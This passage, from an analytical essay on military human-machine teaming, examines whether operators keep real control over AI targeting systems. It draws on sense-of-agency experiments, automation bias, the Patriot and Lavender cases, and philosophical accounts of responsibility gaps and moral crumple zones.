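One way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the operator and the software disagree. If the pilot says that the aircraft is an airliner and the drones hold fire, her judgement directs them. If the drones follow the software's list because she never has time to dispute it, she is part of a minotaur, and an implant would only make her faster. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* describes how Israeli personnel often approved targets from a system called Lavender after only 20 seconds' consideration. Making those people faster might just have produced more approvals per hour.

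Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that which one a team is depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the AI, the larger unit is a centaur. Barad would say it depends on where we make the cut. The boundary still matters in practice, because the officer may be able to cancel the mission while nobody in the squad can refuse a particular target.

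### Changing the network instead

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, argues that AI command systems redistribute cognition across a network of people, data, models and interfaces, rather than simply making military decisions faster. Machines take over much of the work of sorting data, spotting anomalies and suggesting explanations, while people interpret the picture, judge the risks and decide what to do.

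In his opening example, software detects that some armoured vehicles are too spread out for a defensive formation and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They have the software search for signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it revises its analysis as evidence arrives. The soldiers contribute ideas about what the enemy may be doing, and those ideas would not improve if the soldiers could type faster or had a faster connection.

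Pfaff therefore measures success by how well the whole network fits its surroundings and adapts to them. He wants designers to preserve human judgement, make uncertainty visible and give people feedback. This seems more promising than enhancing one operator, who can't restore information that the software has filtered out. However, his division of labour is less clear than it sounds, because deciding which formation counts as an anomaly is already interpretation, and the soldiers may never look at a formation that the software classifies as normal. A network could also adapt well without anyone in it understanding why. Pfaff's measures would need to include whether commanders have the means and the time to find out what the software left out.

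### Keeping control by merging with AI

Some people outside the armed forces also hope that humans can keep control of AI by joining with it. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued for years that people exchange information with computers too slowly and need a much faster connection. In 2019 he said that such a connection would let people "go along for the ride" as AI advanced. However, people could have that connection and still not control the AI.

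"Cyborgism", a 2023 post by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus on the forum LessWrong, makes a more careful proposal that needs no implant. It suggests that AI safety researchers use language models as extensions of their own thinking. The model writes many possible continuations of a text, and the researcher chooses among them and steers the next round. The researcher is supposed to supply the goals and the long-term direction, so that nobody has to build an AI that pursues goals of its own.

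The main objection to both ideas is that a faster channel does not make a person's judgement her own. Suppose an implant delivers an AI's plan, with all its reasons, in a tenth of a second. The user still needs time and independent knowledge to find out whether the plan is good. If the implant also makes the plan feel convincing, she may approve it without judging it. Kamienski fears that an AI connected to the brain could steer a person's reasoning while feeling like her own judgement.

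"Cyborgism" is less exposed to the objection because the researcher can read each continuation and reject them all. That slow human step protects her judgement, but it also means her method can't keep up with an AI that doesn't pause for her review. If she speeds it up by letting the model choose as well, she again lacks control over a fast machine, which is the problem merging was supposed to solve.

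## Do operators who feel in control have it?

Kamienski fears that a device could steer a pilot's reasoning while its influence felt like her own judgement. She would then sincerely say afterwards that she had been in control, but her report would be unreliable. Psychologists have tested how far we can trust such reports, often by giving people false information about what their actions do. They call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency.

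### How psychologists measure the feeling

The simplest method is to ask people, after each trial or block of trials, whether they felt in control or caused the result. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, explain that the answer is a judgement people make by looking back at what happened. People also have a more immediate feeling of causing a result, such as a lamp coming on when they press a switch, but they hardly notice this feeling unless the lamp stays dark.

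Psychologists measure the immediate feeling with intentional binding, an illusion in which the time between a voluntary act and its effect seems shorter than it is. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported it in 2002. People in their experiment pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock like Libet's to report when each event had happened. They placed the key press about 15 milliseconds too late and the tone about 46 milliseconds too early, which made the gap about 60 milliseconds too short. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch, the gap seemed longer than it was. In a quicker version of the test, people estimate the length of the gap directly.

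People can't easily adjust binding to please the experimenter, but psychologists dispute whether it has much to do with intention. In 2012, Marc Buehner found that people also underestimated the gap when a machine pressed the key, as long as they knew that the key press caused the effect. The illusion was stronger when they pressed it themselves. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) describes a model in which the brain estimates whether two events have a common cause, based on its prior belief that they do, the observed delay, the uncertainty of each signal and how soon it expects an effect to follow. If this model is correct, binding partly measures how strongly people believe that one event caused another, which they can also believe about events they don't control.

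The two measures can also disagree. Didion and her colleagues had people press a key to instruct a computer, whose action then led to a further outcome. They were concerned about the complexity of this task, so they added a second experiment based on a game. People showed binding for the computer's action but not for the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. Similarly, an officer who orders a drone to attack a particular truck might not immediately feel that she destroyed it, but still correctly conclude that she did. Didion and her colleagues therefore recommend that designers prompt users to reflect on what they have caused instead of relying on the immediate feeling.

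### More automation, less feeling

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. A message then reported whether the conflict was over. There were four levels of automation:

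| Level | Choosing the heading | Setting it | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant did nine trials at each level and estimated the delay before the message, which was actually 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With every step up in automation, the delays seemed longer and the ratings fell. Within individuals, longer estimated delays went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84.

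The result is clear, but the experiment was small. Each person's correlation comes from only four points, and automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. At level 4, people had no button to press, so they judged a slightly different interval, which began with a light and a sound.

The most informative comparison is between the first three levels, where nothing happened until the participant pressed the button. Participants' power to start or withhold the manoeuvre (the earlier measure *C*) was therefore the same at all three levels, but their sense of agency fell, apparently because they had done less of the choosing and setting. The feeling tracked something that matters for control and that a record of button presses would miss. But it wouldn't show whether the heading an operator chose was a good one.

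*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails. One proposal is that they perform badly partly because they have lost their sense of agency over the equipment. That is plausible, but an operator who has only watched for hours also lacks practice and up-to-date information, and either problem could explain the failure on its own.

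Later work suggests that the amount of automation isn't the only influence on operators' sense of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* builds on the flight study and, as its title indicates, links that sense to how reliable the assistance is. David Coyle had earlier found that a high level of computer assistance reduced people's sense of agency even when it helped them achieve their goals. A designer who tried to maximise the feeling of control might therefore remove help that people need.

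### Cursors that ignore the brain

Brain–computer interfaces let experimenters separate the feeling of control from actual control more thoroughly, because the user doesn't move and has no sensation of having moved. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand, while electrodes on the scalp picked up the signals. The participants could use the device reasonably well. In the first of the two studies, the software read their signals correctly about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for guessing.

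The experimenters then delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, made it go the wrong way, or moved it at random regardless of the person's brain signals. After each trial, the participants said whether they had felt they were controlling it.

| What the cursor did | How often people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the signals at once | 84% of trials |
| Followed the signals 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
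| Went the opposite way | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% on average, with large differences between people |

The random cursor shows that people can feel in control of something they don't control. Participants tended to say they were in control when the cursor happened to move in the direction they had been told to aim for. When it did so roughly 65 per cent of the time, they were about equally likely to answer yes or no. How well the software had read their brain signals explained almost nothing more about their answers.

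People made the opposite error with the reversed cursor. It depended on their brain signals just as much as the normal cursor did, and anyone who knew about the reversal could have moved it left by imagining a movement of the right hand. People mostly didn't feel in control because the cursor went where they didn't want it to go. They were right that they weren't achieving their aim, but they had more influence over this cursor than over the random one.

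Experimenters have also used false feedback to encourage users, and *Mine Works Better* summarises several such studies. In one, adding fake successes to a robot's genuine responses raised the apparent success rate from 80 to 90 per cent and users' agency ratings from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another, flattering feedback helped people who were doing badly to improve, but people who had been doing well got worse at producing the required brain signals. An army that reassured its operators this way could reduce their control while making them feel more in control.

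The feeling of control is still some evidence of control. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) found that people operating a robotic hand by imagining movements felt less agency when they had less control over it. Mostly accurate feedback gives people a fair idea of how well they are doing, but neither they nor an investigator can tell how reliable that idea is without knowing whether the feedback is accurate.

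### A man whose hand did the opposite

Watching a screen is a poor substitute for feeling a limb move, so in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man whose device moved his own hand. He was paralysed by a spinal cord injury in his neck and had used his implant for two years. Its 96 channels read signals from the part of the brain that controls hand movements. When software recognised the movement he was attempting, such as opening his hand, a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles to carry it out.

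In more than 800 trials, the experimenters stimulated the participant's muscles to produce either the movement he had attempted or its opposite. A virtual arm on a monitor hid his real one, so they could also show him a different movement from the one the stimulation produced. He said he was in control in every trial in which both the stimulation and the virtual arm matched his attempt, and in under 8 per cent of those in which neither did. He also said so in 69 per cent of trials in which only the stimulation matched, and in 52 per cent of those in which only the virtual arm matched, although his real hand was then doing the opposite of what he intended.

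Sight therefore had less influence on this man than the physical sensations of the movement, which the cursor users didn't have. Those sensations also improved his actual control. The software recognised his commands more accurately when the stimulation produced the movement he was attempting, and less accurately when it produced the opposite. Correct visual feedback didn't improve accuracy. An interface that gives the user accurate bodily feedback may strengthen both the feeling of control and control itself.

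Serino and colleagues also found that their software worked better when their participant felt in control, even in one of the conditions that combined correct and incorrect feedback. They suggest that the feeling contributes to performance. It is also possible that a clearer brain signal produced both the stronger feeling and the software's better performance. They caution that their one participant was exceptionally practised and may have learned to recognise patterns of stimulation that a new user would find meaningless.

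Two later studies tested the same man. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) asked him to use a clock to report when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved and when he had heard a tone that followed. When the sleeve closed his hand without his intending it, he placed the movement about 170 milliseconds later than when he had intended it. Intending the movement thus seemed to make him perceive it as earlier, closer to the intention. But his intention made no difference to when he thought he had heard the tone, and the study only partly reproduced the classic binding between act and effect. Results from one participant can't settle the dispute about binding, but they are another reason not to treat it as a simple measure of intention.

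Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, went back to the 210 trials in which the man had seen one movement and felt another. His brain showed a slow rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and the point it had reached in its cycle about a quarter of a second before his hand moved helped predict whether he would say that he had been in control. In a new experiment with healthy people and scalp electrodes, brain rhythms before the movement again correlated with ratings of agency, though this replicated the general idea more than the exact result. Since the rhythm comes before the feedback, two operators could see the same thing happen and differ about whether they had done it.

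### A finger that moves early

In the trials where he was asked about control, the man with the implant had to attempt a movement before the sleeve would produce one. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) moved people's fingers before people had time to do so themselves, and looked for a way to do this that still left them feeling responsible for the movement. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen with the ring finger as fast as they could whenever a target appeared. Unaided, they took about 267 milliseconds. During the test, a single electrical pulse to the forearm bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors masked the tingling from the pulse. After each of 50 taps, the participants chose a number from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

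When the pulse came just as the target appeared, people reacted in about 48 milliseconds but gave an average rating of only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, close to their normal reaction time, the average rating was 6.8, but the pulse no longer made them faster. A pulse 160 milliseconds after the target made people about 80 milliseconds faster, and they still tended to feel that they had started the movement. In a second study, this timing preserved significantly more of that feeling than the usual practice with such devices. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "without compromising agency", but the abstract claims only that the method doesn't *fully* compromise it.

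The people in this experiment always wanted to tap, so they had no reason to object when the pulse made them do it. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may be about to hold fire. If a device bent his trigger finger after 160 milliseconds, he would have shot somebody he might have spared, and he might believe afterwards that he had decided to shoot. The same doubt would apply to testimony from a soldier using Koecke's Mode B, in which the gun fires on the brain's response to a target. Nobody has tested this with decisions about whether to act, so we don't know how many people would wrongly believe the decision was theirs.

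Lopes and other researchers later treated the missing decision as a flaw. In *myo action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the user of such a device decides not to hit. They say that earlier devices force one outcome and override the user's intention. Their own device speeds up the movement only after it detects electrical activity in the muscles, which indicates that the user has begun to act. The user therefore has a better claim to have started the movement.

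Lopes and his co-authors have also tried to speed up people's reactions without moving them at the critical moment. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, found that people still reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster after training, with the device removed, if the training had preserved their sense of agency. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, turned to magnetic stimulation of the brain. The field is still at an early stage. Twenty-four specialists met for a week to set its research agenda, and their report, *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026), includes among the open questions how to ensure that the computer's actions match the user's intentions.

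### Accepting what the machine proposes

For most operators of today's weapons, automation bias is a greater danger than misjudging whether they pressed the button. They look at a screen and press the button themselves, with no electrodes on their arms, so they can hardly doubt that they pressed it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half of the students also had a computer aid that was usually correct. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97 per cent. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. They had the information they needed to overrule the aid, and no one was rushing them.

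Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants learned what a human analyst or an AI system had concluded and could then change their answers. The experimenters also varied whether they described this adviser as highly competent.

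People's willingness to rely on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. People's reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, their self-confidence and how the adviser was described.

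This is worrying for armies that plan to give operators a short course on AI, because the course might move them from mild suspicion to excessive trust. The experiment doesn't prove that it would, since it didn't train anybody and only compared people who already differed in what they knew. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. Professional experience may help, but it may not be enough, since the radiologists described earlier also followed wrong suggestions.

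The result also concerns only one kind of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one military system often don't apply to another, and that debates should name the specific system. Armies have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Newer products include Clearview AI's face recognition, offered to Ukraine, and Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar and social media and, according to the company, answers questions in plain English. The paper lists automation bias among the common objections to decision support, along with action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

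Their point limits how widely we should apply the aircraft experiment. The experiment is fairly close to the work of an operator who must accept or reject a label on a vehicle. It is less relevant to an officer who reads a language model's summary of a hundred reports. She may accept the summary without noticing what it left out, and she gives no second answer that would show she has changed her mind.

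### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias has probably contributed to deaths in combat, though it is much harder to isolate outside the laboratory. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

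The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, apparently flying straight at the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats but had spent little time on spotting false alarms, and their battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited their ability to check with anyone else. They followed their procedures and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

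The system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers into a ready state but gave no order to fire. The system was in an automatic mode and launched once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, people deliberately readied the launchers without understanding that doing so would release the missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado knew they were firing but misidentified the target.

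The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance. It said that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted the many opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. As an invented example, if the units made five million observations and misread one in a million, they would report five false threats. An operator could work for weeks without seeing a false threat and have good reason to trust the screen when one appeared.

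Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that such accidents reflect a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined several disasters closely, including the Patriot shootdowns and the 1988 case in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. They conclude that automation has gradually reduced operators to supervising machines. Operators have little to do for most of a shift, and then must judge within moments whether a complicated system is wrong. To do this, they need to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know what is happening around them, and be able to question what it proposes. Bode and Watts think operators often lack these things and states have come to accept the diminished role as normal.

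Their work shows how a person can keep the final decision but lose most of what made it useful. It can't show how often this happens, because they relied on public sources and looked closely at disasters, while a crew that notices a false alarm and holds fire may never appear in a public report. No one seems to have measured whether the Patriot crews felt in control. We know what their equipment displayed and roughly how long they had, but calling their mistake automation bias is an inference from the result, since a careful crew with the same display and the same minute to decide might also have fired.

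### What is known about Lavender

Most of the evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza, comes instead from people who spoke anonymously. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The *Guardian* reported on their accounts the same day. The 20-second approvals described in the previous section come from this testimony, and no published official record confirms them.

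| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A tool called Lavender exists and brings together intelligence about members of armed groups | The officers and the military, though the military calls it a database |
| It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | The officers |
| A check of a sample found that about one name in ten was wrong | The officers |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man | The officers |
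| Analysts must examine each target independently | The military |

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its information systems were merely tools for analysts. The *Guardian* later drew attention to a 2023 public talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The talk makes the denial harder to accept in its broadest form, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second figure or show what happened to any particular name.

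Both accounts could also be true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Only records of individual approvals could show how often practice departed from the rules, and the military hasn't published them.

If the officers' description is accurate, the check did almost nothing to catch the most important error, which was listing someone who wasn't a militant. Suppose that ten of every 100 names belong to people who aren't militants, and that nine of these ten are men. Confirming that the target is male would remove only one of the ten mistaken names. An officer who had five minutes but still checked only the target's sex would catch no more of them.

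One officer told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He had the power to refuse a name but, by his own account, contributed no judgement. His testimony is also a report of how much control he felt he had, and he gave it after many people had died. He might have an interest in attributing the deaths to a machine, just as the military has an interest in attributing the decisions to its analysts. But he admitted approving targets without examining them, which doesn't flatter him, and several colleagues gave similar accounts. His testimony is therefore serious evidence about how some officers worked, though not about all of them.

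### Asking, recording and testing

An investigator can ask an operator whether she had control of a strike, and her answer can reveal what she understood and intended more directly than any other source. But people revise their sense of agency once they know how things turned out. *Forced Yet Free* cites an experiment in which telling people that they had succeeded or failed changed their judgement of agency, although they had acted in almost the same way. An operator who learns that she hit a school bus may honestly remember having less control than if she had learned that she hit a launcher. It would be better to ask her before she knows the result, but in war that will seldom be possible.

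Logs don't depend on whether the operator felt in control. They can show what was on the screen, when she pressed the button, and whether a refusal would have reached the weapon in time, but not why she pressed it. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time to assess a tank she has been watching all morning but far too little to assess a name she has never seen.

Tests can go further, because the tester knows the right answers. During an exercise with live weapons disconnected, an army could slip false targets into an operator's list and count how many she refused. It could also ask how confident she was in each refusal, to learn whether her feeling of control predicts her performance on that equipment. But an operator in an exercise knows that nobody will die and probably expects some trick targets. In combat she may be tired and frightened, and she may have seen 500 correct labels in a row. A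 bad result in the exercise is therefore strong evidence that she would do no better in war, while a good result shows only that she can tell the targets apart under easier conditions.

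## Who answers for harm if agency is shared?

Records and tests can show how well an operator could judge a target, but after a wrong strike people also want to know who should answer for it. If the capacity to act belongs to an assemblage, it becomes easy to say that the assemblage killed the victims and nobody in particular did.

Inquiries can reach a similar result without any theory. In August 2021, an American strike team followed a white car in Kabul for hours, mistook its driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An air force investigator attributed the error to confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

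An invented case helps test the different answers. A data supplier sells an army photographs of vehicles. Its workers, who are paid by the picture, have carelessly labelled many tipper lorries with raised beds as missile launchers. A developer trains targeting software on the photographs. Her tests show that it makes more mistakes on farmland than in desert, and she mentions this in an appendix to the manual. A commander who hasn't read the appendix uses the software in a farming district at harvest time and allows 15 seconds for each target. An operator approves a vehicle with a score of 91, and the missile kills four people who were unloading grain. The supplier, developer, commander and operator can each truthfully say that the strike would not have happened without the other three.

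### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

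Machines that go on learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that remembers what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, and steers accordingly. If it drives into a hole, the operator on Earth didn't send it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Nobody in such a case has enough control to justly take responsibility, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He doesn't think better programming would close it, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

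The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
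3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own targets, because the orders influenced its choice without determining it.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that doesn't suffer in a way we find morally compelling.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as the minimum respect due to an enemy. He argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and that an army that can't tell them treats its enemies like vermin.

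Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to answer for what they do. But a commander can evidently be guilty of sending out fighters who can't be responsible for themselves. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children and using them to fight. The same could be true of someone who sends out autonomous weapons. Sparrow might answer that Lubanga was convicted for using the children, not for the killings they committed. Even so, the relatives of the dead can be told that the commander was at fault because he sent something he couldn't control to a place where they lived. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

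The gap argument and the idea of distributed agency can both leave no one answerable for harm. Matthias and Sparrow worry that the machine is too independent of people, while the ministry that blames the assemblage says its people depended too much on the machine. The lorry case fits neither description well. The software learned nothing after delivery, and a human approved the target, a step that Sparrow thinks avoids his dilemma for now. But he adds that a version of the problem remains when a pilot relies crucially on an AI system to identify targets. In the lorry case, the developer knew about the errors on farmland and the operator could have refused the target, but neither had both the knowledge and the power to refuse.

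### What posthumanists put in place of blame

Barad's account of responsibility follows from the idea of the agential cut. In a passage quoted in *Barad's 'fine details' and/as hyperrealism*, Barad writes that we are "responsible for the cuts that we help enact" because we are part of the process through which the world takes shape, not because we choose the cuts.

In the lorry case, the supplier's workers separated launchers from lorries, the developer set the score above which a vehicle would appear on the screen, the commander marked out the district, and the operator turned a vehicle into a target. Under Barad's principle, they are all responsible. The principle also applies to whoever investigates the strike, because writing "operator error" in a report singles out the operator and leaves out everyone else. That is a useful warning, but the principle doesn't distinguish an operator with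 15 seconds from a commander with weeks to prepare, because it holds people responsible regardless of how much choice they had.

In Kleinman's interview *Intra-actions*, Barad says responsibility means enabling others to respond, which better distinguishes how much each person has to answer for. The people unloading grain had no chance to show what they were doing, and the operator had little chance to question the score. By this standard, the commander has the most to answer for because he set the time limit.

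Bennett is more reluctant to blame anyone. She writes that the charge of blame "will not quite stick" to the assemblage behind the 2003 blackout, and she finds it hard to assign the most punitive kind of moral responsibility to the directors of FirstEnergy, an Ohio company whose power plant failed early on. She thinks people's ethical responsibility may lie in how they respond to the assemblages they belong to, including whether they try to leave those that are likely to do harm and join those with better prospects. Bennett compares a person in this position to someone cycling on gravel, who can lean one way or the other but doesn't entirely determine where the bicycle goes.

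Bennett does not go quite so far as to argue that FirstEnergy was not responsible for the blackout, though Cubitt (2010) reads her that way. She wants investigators to look for the sources of harm in more places, including selfish intentions, and she considers outrage indispensable at times. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout was more definite than she is, and found among other things that FirstEnergy had failed to keep trees away from its lines. That finding does not imply that the company caused the blackout by itself.

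Bennett's question also applies to people whom an inquiry into the lorry strike might overlook. A worker at the data supplier can ask whether she wants to label pictures for weapons, and the developer can ask whether to keep working for an army that doesn't read her warnings. But Bennett's question is mostly about what to do next, and the relatives are asking about what has already happened.

Her caution also depends on no one being in charge, which is true of many assemblages but not usually of armies. In an interview, *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (2013), she says that an assemblage has no central head and that no member can consistently determine its course. That may be true of a power grid covering much of a continent, but the commander in the lorry case could have stopped the strikes with one order.

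Suchman's approach would probably be most useful to an investigator. In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2002), she criticised designers for working as if they were outside the settings where other people use their products. She wanted them to take responsibility for their own place in those settings. In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations*, she later located accountability in the relations between people and artefacts. In her view, people meet their responsibility by staying engaged with those relations, without claiming complete control or giving up.

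On this view, the developer has to answer for leaving her warning where no commander was likely to see it, the supplier for not finding out what its labels were for, and the commander for the pace. Each can be answerable without having caused the strike alone. Suchman gives each of them something different to answer for, which Barad's principle doesn't clearly do. She doesn't say how serious each failing is, or what should happen to the people concerned.

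### Networks, partners and commanders

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, addresses harms that nobody intended. He considers networks of people and programs whose separate actions are morally neutral but together produce something good or bad. He proposes holding every agent that helped cause the outcome fully morally responsible, whatever it intended, unless there is a reason to make an exception. He borrows partly from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people answer for certain harms even if they were not at fault.

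A little arithmetic shows why this might be sensible. Suppose four people check every target independently, and each of them misses one wrong target in ten. Then only one wrong target in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1⁴). If each relaxes a little because the other three are also checking, and misses three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through (0.3⁴). Each person's own error rate has tripled, but the number of wrong strikes has risen 81-fold. Somebody who expects to bear full responsibility for the result has a reason to watch what the others are doing as well. (Real checks are rarely independent. A misleading score of 91 may deceive everyone who sees it.)

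Under Floridi's rule, the supplier, the developer, the commander and the operator would each be fully responsible for the lorry strike. That may be a good way to get all four to improve the system, but it describes their conduct poorly, because the operator who followed instructions for 15 seconds would start with the same responsibility as the commander who chose the 15 seconds.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks there are fewer gaps than Matthias and Sparrow suppose. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he accepts that military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency but denies that they act on their own. People start them, supervise them and manage what they do, so he describes the arrangement as a collaboration with humans as the senior partners. When the collaboration goes wrong, he thinks we should look first to the people in charge. On this view, the commander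 answers for the task he set, and perhaps the operator for her supervision, but the account hardly covers the supplier. It also assumes that the humans really are senior. An operator who has to keep up with a list may be a supervisor in name only, as in Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur teams.

Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes that his forces commit if he has effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. But this rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. In the lorry case, the operator honestly believed that the lorry was a launcher, and an honest mistake like this is not normally a war crime. Software can't commit a war crime either, so nobody is liable under this rule. If the commander had known that the software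 kept hitting farm workers and continued to use it, a prosecutor might still pursue him for his own orders.

Armed forces also discipline commanders without proving a crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes an American naval captain who loses her command because her ship negligently collides while she is asleep. A captain answers for the ship even when she is not on the bridge. Filler applies the same rule to artificial intelligence and concludes that a commander can delegate a task to software but keeps the responsibility. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* likewise replies to Sparrow that the chain of command can settle who is responsible.

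Filler blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not on the technology. He also says that commanders can't ethically or legally use a system if they can't reliably understand how it will behave where they plan to use it. An army that followed this rule would have few gaps, but it would avoid them by not using Sparrow's autonomous aircraft, which is what Sparrow recommends.

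Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance by agreeing to answer for what the machine does as a condition of taking a prestigious office. A general who had signed such an agreement would have good reason to read the appendix about farmland. If she had read it and kept the software away from farms, but something unforeseeable went wrong, she could still resign or apologise on the army's behalf. Sending her to prison would be unjust, because signing the agreement wouldn't make her guilty of anything.

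### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, by putting the blame on a human who had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. It emerged later that managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

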